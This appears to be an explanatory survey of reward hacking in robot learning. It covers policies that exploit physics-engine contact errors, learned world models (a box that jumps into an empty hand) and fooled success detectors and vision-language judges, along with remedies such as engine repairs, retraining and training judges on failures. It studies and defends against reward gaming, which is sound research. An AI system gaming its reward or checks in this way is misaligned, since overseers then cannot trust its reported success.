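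Randomisation helps much less with a fault that all the conditions share. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in its basket at 300 slightly different positions, with no robot present, and changed one setting at a time.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown out of position | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 | 3.3 |
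| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 1.4 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |

Making the can ten times heavier barely changed how often the physics engine threw it, so randomising its mass would not have stopped a policy from learning to exploit the error. Giving the solver more iterations per step, which engineers often do to improve accuracy, nearly doubled the can's exit speed.

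Limiting the separation speed worked, but NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* notes that it also slows the response to collisions. When Zhou and colleagues applied the 1 metre per second limit for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. Correcting the triangle threshold worked better. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before the repair, and none of the new episodes contained an artifact. Its results on 39 other tasks hardly changed. This kind of repair depends on finding the faulty line of code, so it can't be used on a learned world model, which has no such line.

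Because PhysX and MuJoCo differ, it makes sense to test each trained policy in a second engine, where a trick that depends on how the first engine pushes overlapping objects apart should fail. The settings matter as much as the engine. Bullet, a third engine, separated a 20 mm overlap at 1.02 metres per second by default and at 10.22 with stronger error correction. A sound policy may also fail the test, since Wong and colleagues cite a manipulation study in which position errors were about three times as large with one contact engine as with another. And if engineers copy a friction coefficient of 100 into the second engine, the implausible grasps it allows will pass the test.

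Replay audits such as SimuGuard also have limits. Its detector looks for sudden jumps in speed, so it would miss an object held steadily by excessive friction. On the can task, human raters agreed with 37 of 40 flags, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags were correct, so people still have to review them. The overlap check in *IndustReal* measures the shapes directly, so it would not detect the error when the engine reports an overlap that doesn't exist.

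*ConCent* (Kim, Saito et al., 2026) argues that randomisation often fails for tasks with complicated contacts, and uses a real demonstration instead. It adjusts the objects' contact surfaces in the simulator until replaying the demonstration reproduces the recorded motion. It then rewards the policy for making the same contacts in the same order, and trains a VLA model on the result. On a real robot, the model inserted a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole in 16 of 20 attempts. A policy trained with the original surfaces and a hand-written reward succeeded in 6.

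Both parts of the method seem necessary. In 20 attempts per method, policies trained with the contact reward and the original surfaces succeeded only 4 times, and those trained with the hand-written reward and the adjusted surfaces succeeded 10 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to policies drifting into unrealistic contacts. However, an inaccurate simulator could also have caused those failures without the policies exploiting its errors, and 20 attempts per method is a small sample.

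### Does the real robot filter exploits out?

Wong and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality for a policy π as

G(π) = score in simulation − score on the real robot.

An exploit that depends on false physics raises only the simulated score, so a test on a real robot should expose it. This fits the real-robot trials in *A Balanced Data Diet*, where policies that grasped the part cleanly and inserted it directly transferred better than those that exploited simulated contact. The main problem in such cases is that the policy doesn't work on the real robot, though a failing robot can still break things.

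This filter works only if someone tests on real hardware, and many policies are compared only in simulation. Wong and colleagues report that navigation agents learned to slide along simulated walls. With sliding on by default, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.603, and it rose to 0.875 after researchers adjusted the collision response. Contact artifacts can also distort rankings. When Zhou and colleagues compared five models, the ranking in the repaired engine matched the ranking on a real robot, while a different model came first in the original engine. On another benchmark, however, correcting for artifacts changed no ranking. A policy that depends only slightly on false friction may also pass a short real-world test, because it drops things only occasionally.

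An exploit that does not depend on simulator errors can also work on a real robot. A real arm can flip a brick, hold it indefinitely, pull a cabinet door by its edge or move a table that is not bolted down. If the reward counts any of these as success, the simulated and real scores will agree even though the robot has not done the intended task.

*A Balanced Data Diet* gives a milder example, in which a policy trained to screw a nut onto a bolt kept dropping the nut onto the bolt and flipping it over instead of seating it. The team suspected the reward, which required a particular side of the nut to face up even though the nut was symmetric. After they removed that requirement and adjusted the scale of the robot's movements, the policy completed the task. Because the requirement was part of the reward, more accurate contact physics would not have corrected it.

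Training directly on hardware avoids simulator errors, but a policy can still come to depend on incidental features of its surroundings. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two electrical signals apart. The circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the lab, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled parts that seemed disconnected, the circuit performed worse. A robot arm that trains at one table could come to depend on a sticky patch there and keep passing its tests until someone moved it to another table.

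## What changes when the simulator is a learned world model?

Practice on real hardware is slow because someone has to watch each attempt and reset the scene. Researchers can instead record a limited number of real attempts, train a network called a world model to predict what follows each action, and let the policy practise on those predictions. The physics doesn't have to be written by hand, which helps with materials that physics engines simulate badly, such as cloth or a scoop of peanuts. But the predictions are unreliable in situations with few recorded examples, and the policy can find those situations during training.

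### Practising on generated video

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, describe a typical way to train a VLA model like this:

1. The VLA model receives an image and an instruction, and outputs the next eight actions.
2. The world model, a video generator adapted to take robot actions as input, receives those actions, the first image of the attempt and the four latest images. It generates the next eight frames.
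3. A separate reward model scores the new frames for task completion.
4. The latest frames go back to the VLA model, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.
5. The training software compares the rewards of several such attempts and makes the actions from the above-average ones more probable.

Researchers call a robot's attempts inside a learned world model "imagined." Only the starting images come from a camera, and the model predicts the rest. Unlike a physics engine, a video generator stores only pixels, so a second network has to estimate the reward from the predicted video. Some world models predict joint angles and speeds instead of video.

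### Why the errors gather where the policy goes

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why imagined attempts go wrong. The world model builds each prediction on its own earlier frames, so a small early error grows. And as the policy changes, it tries actions that the recordings do not cover.

Training steers the policy toward actions whose success the world model overestimates. If the model wrongly predicts that a bad grasp will succeed, the policy receives more reward and repeats that grasp. The policy also moves away from good grasps that the model wrongly predicts will fail, because they receive less reward.

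A learned world model often errs in the policy's favour, because the recordings it is trained on are mostly successful demonstrations. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded actions in a world model that they had adapted to their tasks using only expert demonstrations. The model showed success in 11 of the 20 interactions that had failed in reality, and in 28 of the 30 that had succeeded. Of the 39 successes it showed, 11 (28%) were therefore false.

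*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in published models. On one set of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, a model scored about 80% of 484 verified failures above the midpoint of its success scale. Changes to the scene can also mislead a world model. *WorldFailBench* (2026) gives an example in which a model kept predicting high success rates after someone had moved a basket and the policy's actual success rate had collapsed.

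Singh (2026) found no falls in 10,000 recorded steps of a simulated four-legged robot in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Models trained on those steps predicted falls in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes. When policies trained in those models controlled the robot in a physics engine, it fell in every test episode.

### The box that jumped into the hand

In the clearest manipulation case, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot. A reward network scored each frame by its resemblance to frames that a person had marked as showing the task. The policy learned from scratch inside the world model, without copying demonstrations or being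 penalized for departing from them.

It found two exploits. In one, it moved the empty hand into a lifting pose, and the box jumped into its grasp. In the other, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The first probably worked because a hand in that pose usually held the box in the recordings, so the network had learned to associate the pose with holding the box.

The team recorded the exploiting policies running on the real robot, where the box obeyed ordinary physics. They added the recordings to the training data, retrained the world model and the reward network, and trained a new policy. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1 hour of data per round and 4.4 hours in total. An operator wearing a headset also steered the robot inside the model to look for weak spots.

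The two exploits no longer moved the box when replayed in the retrained model. On the real robot, the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated demonstrations and 1 for a policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. These results compare training methods, not the world model before and after the repair, so they do not show how much the extra data helped. Ten attempts per policy are also too few to distinguish a score of 8 from a score of 7.

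Another failure in the same study came from the reward, so a more accurate world model would not have fixed it. A four-legged robot trained with PPO to push a cube into a goal learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting a small reward each time. The team got a usable policy by doubling the length of the training episodes.

### Almost every imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two versions of what actions do. Write J(π) for a policy's expected return in reality and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the world model. The model is exploitable if two policies π and π′ exist such that

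J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

On the G1, π could be a policy that reaches for the handle and sometimes grasps it, and π′ could be one that moves into the lifting pose with an empty hand.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, a world model avoids exploitation only if its predicted returns rank all the policies in the same order as the real returns, or if either the predicted or the real return is the same for every policy. If the two returns rise fastest in different directions, some small change to a policy's action probabilities raises the predicted return and lowers the real one, which is exploitation. If they rise fastest in the same direction everywhere, they rank all the policies identically.

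The theorem also holds when the set contains only near-optimal policies, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given situation. It usually applies under a KL penalty too, because the policies close to a starting policy usually form a set of this kind, though the penalty can limit how far training moves towards an exploit. Skalse and colleagues showed that an imperfect but unhackable reward nearly always exists for a finite list of policies, but there is no such guarantee for world models.

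Like its counterpart for rewards, the theorem proves only that a misranked pair exists, and the difference in return may be trivial. The paper therefore also asks when a model can't misrank two policies by more than a tolerance ε, measured both in the model and in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to the same set of outcomes. Large misrankings are impossible if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return, is no longer than

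H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps, or about a second at the G1 policy's rate of ten actions per second. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model 100 times more accurate (δ = 0.0001).

Because δ is the model's worst-case error, a single prediction of an impossible event can make the guarantee useless. The original G1 model predicted that the box would jump when it would actually stay put, which puts δ close to 1. The formula then gives H = 1 + ε, or two steps if ε = 1. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions. The theorem therefore explains why shorter horizons are safer, but it does not provide a usable horizon limit for a model that generates video.

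### Retraining on the policy's own attempts

Guo and colleagues repair the world model and improve the policy in the same loop. For each of five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, opening a book and scooping snacks, a real arm makes 50 attempts, and a person labels each a success or failure. The team retrains the world model on these attempts, then uses it to generate 500 imagined ones. A reward model scores the imagined attempts, and the team keeps those above a threshold as apparent successes. They then train the VLA model to copy these and the real successes.

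After two rounds, the success rate had risen by 39.2 percentage points, and Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to the imagined attempts. The real failures made the world model much less likely to show failed interactions succeeding. In the replay test, it now did so for only 1 of the 20 failures, but it reproduced 26 of the 30 successes, down from 28.

This loop resembles the G1 repair, but its policy has less opportunity to exploit the world model because it starts from a competent VLA model and copies selected attempts. The G1 policy started from scratch and searched for whatever scored highest. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also feeds an improved policy's attempts back to its world model, and reports real-world gains of 36.7 and 26.6 points on two tasks after two rounds.

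The accuracy of the world model affects the result even when the amount of practice is the same. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) ran a version of Guo and colleagues' procedure with two world models on four real tasks. Policies that used the model designed to follow actions more closely had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher than policies that used a model trained on expert data. Each success rate comes from 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is three trials.

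A world model may learn more from altered demonstrations than from a policy's own failures. Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, changed the actions partway through, for example by releasing the object too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. The world model could then learn how different actions from the same starting point lead to different outcomes. With the same number of failures, this training produced an average difference of 0.124 between the scores of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for training on a policy's fresh failures. On a real arm, the share of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%.

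Xu and colleagues also warn against judging a repair only by how rarely the model scores failures as successes. On the longest LIBERO tasks, their model did so for only 2.5% of failures, but it also scored 99.4% of successes as failures.

### Imagining only the decisive seconds

WoVR combines retraining with shorter imagined attempts. Many of these begin from real images recorded just before a critical moment, often one where the current policy fails. The world model then has to predict the grasp but not the long approach, where errors would build up. Starting episodes partway through a successful run made rewards easier to find in the Lego team's work, and a similar method here keeps the predictions more accurate. Jiang and colleagues compared success rates on LIBERO after training with the same number of recorded attempts, and also tested on two real arms.

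| Training | LIBERO, all tasks | LIBERO, long tasks | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model | 44.6% | 14.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| WMPO, an earlier world-model method | 50.9% | 13.8% | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% | 80.0% | 28.9% |

WMPO gained nothing on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. WoVR also uses a different video generator, so the table does not isolate the effect of the shorter attempts. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) proposes combining short imagined attempts with a limit on how far the policy moves from its pretrained behaviour, but does not yet test the idea.

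### Discounting suspicious video

HaWMPO leaves the world model as it is and reduces the reward for unreliable predictions. A further network estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each generated clip departs from what a real camera would have recorded. If that score is H, the reward R becomes

(1 − αH) · R,

where the engineer chooses α. On 50 clips that people had checked, the network gave a faulty clip a higher score than a sound one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did worse than chance, so a sharp picture is no evidence of correct physics.

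On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, but the same training without the discount reached 60.9%. The discount raised the success rate by 8 percentage points on one group and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third, where a larger α worked better. On a real G1, Chen and colleagues counted 32 successes in 40 attempts, compared with 29 for a WoVR baseline and 27 for the original policy.

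The formula suggests one reason for the modest effect. With α = 0.3, the setting used in most of these tests, a completely false success still keeps 70% of its reward. The training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of attempts by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If one attempt falsely succeeds and the rest earn nothing, this rescaling cancels the discount, and training reinforces the false success as strongly as it would at full reward. The discount matters only when the group also contains more believable successes.

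### Asking people which video is realistic

People can spot a jumping box without knowing how to operate a robot. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgements to correct the world model directly. A person compares two imagined attempts and picks the more physically realistic one. Training then adjusts the model so that

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

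matches the choices, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the two attempts. The question has to be about realism. Someone asked which attempt did the task better might well choose the one in which the box leaps into the hand.

Each answer carries little information, so RENEW collects answers about situations in which several copies of the model make different predictions. In simulated mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 84–88% to 94–97%, depending on the maze's size. Answers about randomly chosen situations raised it only to 90–93%. A world model learned from preferences alone needed about a million answers to match one learned from 1,000 observed moves.

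In these tests, a program that knew the true rules of each maze or puzzle gave the answers, and no people or robots took part. The program could detect errors that a person watching a video would miss. A viewer can easily reject a video in which a box teleports, but a grip that holds slightly too well looks much like a real one.

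## How do policies fool sensors and learned judges of success?

A simulator has the position of every block, but a real robot doesn't, so someone has to find a way to measure whether each attempt worked before the robot can learn from it. A person can label every attempt, but would have to watch the robot for as long as it trains, so engineers try to automate the measurement. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Avi Singh, 2019) mentions thermal cameras that track fluids and vision systems built to track particular objects. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) mentions a simpler success detector, which tracks coloured pixels in part of the camera image to detect when an object is in place.

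Training on real hardware removes the errors of physics engines and world models, but the measurement of success can still be wrong. In one of Singh's experiments, a robot had to drape a cloth smoothly over a box. For comparison, the team trained a policy on a reward that depended only on the distance between the gripper and a goal position. The policy moved the gripper straight to the goal, which satisfied the reward but did not drape the cloth.

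In the two best-known cases of a policy fooling a camera or a contact sensor, one policy moved a hand in front of an object and the other pressed a block against a wall sensor. Both happened in simulation, so they show that training can produce such tricks, but not how often it does so on physical arms.

### Why a few false positives are enough

Suppose a success detector gives 1 point at the end of an attempt that it classes as a success and 0 otherwise. It recognises a real success with probability t, and the robot's honest attempts succeed with probability p, so honest attempts earn about tp on average. Now suppose that some useless behaviour fools the detector with probability f. Training favours the useless behaviour whenever

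f > tp.

Early in training, genuine attempts at the task rarely succeed. If they succeed 5% of the time and the detector recognises every success, a behaviour that fools the detector 10% of the time earns twice as much reward on average as genuine attempts do.

False positives are dangerous when they are tied to a particular behaviour, because the robot can repeat it. Errors that affect all failures equally do much less harm. If the detector recognised real successes with probability t and mistook every kind of failure for a success with the same probability f, a policy with success rate p would earn an average reward of f + (t − f)p. This rises with p as long as t is greater than f, so training would still favour the more successful policy, though it would learn more slowly.

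### A classifier that gave full marks to an odd movement

Before general-purpose judges existed, researchers often trained a separate success detector for each task. They trained a classifier to distinguish images of the finished task from images of the unfinished task, then used its estimated probability of success as the reward.

In an experiment by Singh, a policy that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker learned to move the arm in a peculiar way instead. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. None of the classifier's negative examples looked like that movement. To prevent this in advance, the designers would have needed negative examples covering everything the robot might do.

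The team's first remedy, variational inverse control with events (VICE), takes the classifier's negative examples from the policy's own experience. Training alternates between updating the policy to raise the classifier's score and updating the classifier to separate the user's images of the finished task from images the policy has just produced. If the policy produces an odd arm movement that scores 1.0, images of that movement become negative examples and its score falls.

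A simplified calculation shows both the strength and the weakness of this. Suppose the two sets of images are equally large, and let g(s) and q(s) be how common an image s is among the goal images and the policy's images. The best possible classifier then gives s the score

D(s) = g(s) / (g(s) + q(s)).

An odd arm pose that never appears among the goal images has g(s) = 0, so it scores 0 once the classifier has been trained on it. But a real success also loses reward as the policy achieves it more often. When the policy's images become as common as the user's, a perfect result scores only 0.5.

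VICE also needs thousands of goal images at the start. The team's second remedy reduces that to about 80 by having the robot show a person a few of its own images during training, which the person labels as successes or failures.

### Asking about the likeliest successes

A standard way to choose which examples people label for a classifier is to pick the most uncertain ones, those with scores near 0.5. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) instead selects the images with the highest estimated probability of success.

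Training pushes the policy toward high scores, so false positives matter there. The odd arm movement scored 1.0, so a method that asked only about scores near 0.5 would have missed it. A "no" from the person gives the classifier the most useful kind of negative example, while a "yes" gives it a new goal image, which is valuable when it started with only 80. A "yes" also corrects VICE's mislabeling of the robot's real successes as failures.

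The method learned to push a mug onto a coaster with 25 answers and slightly over an hour of robot time. Putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf and draping the cloth each took fewer than 75 answers and less than four hours.

This takes little human work for a robot that learns from camera images, but the person's answers apply to only one task in one setting. A new mug on a different table may need a new classifier. The person must also be able to tell success from failure in a single image, which is possible for a book on a shelf but not for a screw that might be loose.

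### Treating the robot's images as unlabelled

Some of the images VICE counts as failures are successes, and their share grows as the policy improves. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) addresses the same fault in a closely related method, which trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the robot's attempts. Once the robot can do the task, the classifier can tell them apart only by irrelevant details such as the lighting. It may then give all the robot's attempts a low reward.

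They treat the robot's experience as an unlabelled mixture in which a fraction η of the examples are successes. Let L(X) be the classifier's average penalty when it should have scored every example in a set X as a failure. The penalty on the mixture is a weighted average of the penalties on its successes and its failures:

L(robot) = η · L(successes) + (1 − η) · L(failures).

Nobody knows which examples are the failures, but the expert's demonstrations can stand in for the successes. Rearranging gives the missing term:

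(1 − η) · L(failures) = L(robot) − η · L(expert).

The classifier can therefore learn to recognise failure without labelled failures. If η is 0.2, for instance, one in five examples is a hidden success, and the formula removes their contribution to the penalty. A large network can memorise the demonstrations and push the formula's right-hand side below zero, although a penalty should not be negative, so training keeps it from falling much below zero.

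Xu and Denil apply the same idea to reward models trained on human scores. People score only a small part of what the robot might do, so the model can greatly overestimate the reward elsewhere. A second network learns which states resemble the scored ones, and the robot receives the predicted reward only when that network's output is above 0.5. Otherwise it receives nothing. With this method, the odd arm movement would probably have earned nothing because it resembled none of the examples.

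The reported improvements over both standard methods are large on a benchmark and two manipulation tasks with camera images. The method still has two drawbacks. Someone has to choose η, which rises during training as the robot succeeds more often. Withholding reward from unfamiliar states also withholds it from a good solution that nobody has scored yet.

### Judges for any task

Since about 2023, researchers have tried to replace these single-task classifiers with vision-language models (VLMs), large networks that take images and text and generate text. They give the VLM a video of the attempt and the instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and prompt it for a score.

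*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of learned judges of success and two new judges. In simulation, policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on a learned yes-or-no score did much worse. *RoboReward* therefore uses a scale from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement.

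The main difficulty was a shortage of failures. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, mostly shows robots doing what the instruction asked. A judge trained only on such videos could give every attempt full marks and seldom be corrected. The team produced failures from the successful videos in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure at cleaning the pot, or a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf.
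- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

The 45,072 training examples included artificial failures as well as real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on many tasks. These examples were used to adapt two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as judges. Without the artificial failures, the smaller judge's average error on the full test rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points, although its error on RoboArena hardly changed.

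The test contained 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, and a person had checked every score. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of 22 models, 0.665 points on the five-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had 0.691, GPT-5 had 0.811, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained for reasoning about robots, had 0.906. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because the team used it to filter the examples and showed its explanations to the people who checked them.

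An average error doesn't show how often a judge rewards a failure. An error of 0.665 could mean that two scores in three are off by one point, or that one in six is off by four points and the rest are exact. The second case would be far worse for training. The average also hides large differences between settings. The best model's error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

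Lee and colleagues then used the judges to train a real arm on two tasks, placing a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. The table gives the success rates, each measured over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Average error on the test | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | n/a | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 50% | 80% |
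| A person | n/a | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate judge produced better policies, and a person's labels produced the best. With 20 trials, 80% and 90% differ by only two attempts, but the gap between the two judges on the monkey task is eight attempts.

### Three mistakes on a real arm

Lee and colleagues show three attempts on which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave clearly wrong scores.

In the first, the arm came down to the right of the handle, and the drawer stayed closed. The model rated the attempt 5 out of 5. When the team prompted it to describe the video in detail, it correctly listed the objects on the table, including the label on a can of green beans. But it also described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box, neither of which the video clearly showed. The model seems to have described how a drawer is usually opened.

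In the second, the arm did open the drawer, but the model gave it 2 out of 5. The model's description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, apparently about to grasp it.

In the third video, the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, but the model gave it 5 out of 5 and described the arm lowering the toy onto the towel. A policy could easily exploit this error, because holding the toy in the air is easier than placing it. The Lego arm also ended up holding its brick, but this judge would give the full reward for that.

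In both false successes, the arm failed in an ordinary way, without a cleverly deceptive movement, and the judge scored the failure as a success. Reinforcement learning can start from such accidents and make them more common.

### Scoring progress frame by frame

A score at the end of an attempt gives no information about which movements helped. Other reward models, such as VLAC (2025) and Robometer (2026), therefore estimate progress throughout the video.

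Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, describe how models that judge task progress usually learn. They train on expert videos, with each frame's position in time as its progress label, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% complete. This avoids labeling by hand, but the labels are correct only if progress always increases. It doesn't when a robot drops the object halfway and spends the rest of the attempt trying to recover it.

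VLAC and Robometer add different corrections. VLAC filters its training data by comparing pairs of frames. Robometer also learns from comparisons between whole attempts, including poor and failed ones, and is trained to score the better attempt higher. This lets it use failures even when nobody could sensibly assign a progress percentage to every frame. Its training data cover many types of robot and include videos of people working in kitchens.

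Wu and colleagues tested both on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and MetaWorld. The table shows how well each model ranked successful attempts above failed ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Reward model | LIBERO | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC-8B, as released | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| VLAC-8B, adapted to the benchmark | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Robometer-4B, as released | 0.03 | 0.47 |
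| Robometer-4B, adapted to the benchmark | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| eVTA0, Wu and colleagues' own model | 0.98 | 0.94 |

As released, neither model could tell success from failure on LIBERO. Adapting Robometer to the benchmark helped a lot, but a value of 0.65 on MetaWorld still means it ranked roughly one pair in six in the wrong order, if no scores were tied. The released VLAC-8B was also badly calibrated. Its average squared error in estimating the outcome was 0.63 on both benchmarks, whereas scoring every attempt 0.5 would have given an error of 0.25.

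A competing model's developers ran these tests, and the simulated images differ from the real video that the other models mostly trained on. The figures therefore reflect a reward model's performance in an unfamiliar setting more than its best performance.

The adapted Robometer recognised movement towards the goal much better than movement away from it, with MetaWorld scores of 0.77 and 0.15 respectively. In one failed attempt, a robot lifted a bowl, placed it badly and tipped it over, but the scores Robometer gave stayed high. A policy trained on such scores is rewarded for the promising start and hardly penalised for the failure that follows.

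### When predicted reward rose and success stayed at zero

Gumbsch and colleagues provide the clearest record of a policy exploiting a general-purpose judge. A simulated arm in MetaWorld had to fit a nut onto a peg. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model watched each attempt and gave a reward of 1 or 0, based on the benchmark's standard task description. The researchers recorded the simulator's true reward but never gave it to the policy.

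The policy collected more reward from the judge as training went on, but its true success rate stayed at zero in the published curve, which averages five runs. The judge often registered success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. The policy could earn the reward by reaching that point, and its training gave it no incentive to go further.

Anyone who followed only the reward curve would have concluded that the robot was learning well. On a physical arm, there would have been no second curve to check it against unless a person had labelled some of the attempts.

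### Rewriting the instruction

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge unchanged and searches for a better instruction. It starts with a few successful demonstrations and works as follows:

1. It cuts each demonstration at every time step. The short clips show an unfinished task, and only the clips that reach the end show success.
2. The judge scores the clips using the current instruction.
3. A second VLM receives examples of the judge's mistakes and writes a new instruction.
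4. The software keeps the new instruction if it increases the true negative rate plus 0.01 times the true positive rate.

It repeats this 100 times, restarts the search several times and keeps the best instruction from all the runs. The weight of 0.01 makes avoiding false positives almost the only aim. A judge that always outputs "no" would therefore score nearly as well as a perfect one. Searches that reach an instruction producing such a judge rarely find a better one, so the restarts are necessary.

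On a task in which an arm moves a can into a bin, the results on the clips were:

| Instruction | Unfinished clips scored as success | Finished clips scored as success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% |
| Optimised | 0% | 68.8% |

If these rates held for whole attempts and the robot succeeded 5% of the time, only about 17% of the rewards would go to real successes with the original instruction. With the optimised instruction, all the rewards would go to real successes, but almost a third of successes would earn no reward.

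That second effect lowers the threshold in the inequality f > tp. With p at 5% and t reduced from 1 to 0.688, honest attempts earn reward about 3.4% of the time instead of 5%, so any surviving false positive can fool the judge less often and still be worth exploiting. Some may well have survived, because the clips came only from successful demonstrations. The clips showed the task half done but never a can dropped beside the bin or an arm blocking the view of it.

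The optimised instructions tend to describe what success looks like, for example that a white mug should be fully under the coffee machine. Some describe the scene incorrectly, such as one that calls a blue stick red because the gripper made it look red to the model in the images. Such an instruction works with that judge and camera angle, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that it could fail if the visual conditions change.

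On four MetaWorld tasks, training policies with the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40%, and on one task performance came close to that of training on the true reward. Policies trained with RoboReward, which had ranked first on its own benchmark of real videos, learned none of the four tasks. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-written success criterion. After about 100 episodes, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction, averaged over three runs.

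### Demanding more confidence

Guo and colleagues, whose method improves a VLA model and its world model together, use a threshold instead. Their judge is another version of Qwen3-VL. It was not accurate enough as released, so they trained it on the success labels from the first round of real attempts. It then estimates the probability that the answer to "did the robot complete the instruction?" is yes, and an imagined attempt counts as a success only if

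P(yes) > α.

Raising α makes the judge stricter. Guo and colleagues report that the threshold substantially reduced the number of false positives. A stricter judge also rejects more real successes, but this matters little in their set-up because the world model can generate more attempts and the policy only needs enough good ones to copy.

A threshold helps only if the judge's false positives have lower probabilities than its true positives. It would not have stopped the odd arm movement, which scored 1.0. Using a threshold to select attempts for copying is also safer than using it as a reward, because training a policy to maximise the judge's output will steer it towards movements that push P(yes) above the threshold.

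### Training judges on failures

If judges err because they have seen too few failures, the obvious repair is to show them more. A position paper from June 2026 by Ran Tian, Yilin Wu and Andrea Bajcsy argues that good reward models need data on bad behaviour. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested which failures are worth collecting. They adapted Robometer to five tasks on a real arm using failures from four sources:

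- An operator guided the arm by hand through a failure, then reset the scene and replayed the motion for the camera.
- A pretrained policy attempted the task and often failed.
- A person performed the task badly with their own hands.
- A program altered a successful demonstration in a simulated copy of the scene, for example by releasing the object too early.

The first source takes the most work, and the last takes almost none once someone has built the simulated scene. The team then trained a VLA model on three of the tasks with the original Robometer and with each adapted version. Policies trained with the original succeeded in 40% of trials on average, compared with 60% to 73.3% for the adapted versions. Hand-guided failures gave the highest rate. Each average covers 60 trials, so the best source led to 44 successes and the worst to 36, a difference that could be chance. The failures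 that took less work to collect were still clearly useful, even though some of them showed a human hand or a simulated arm.

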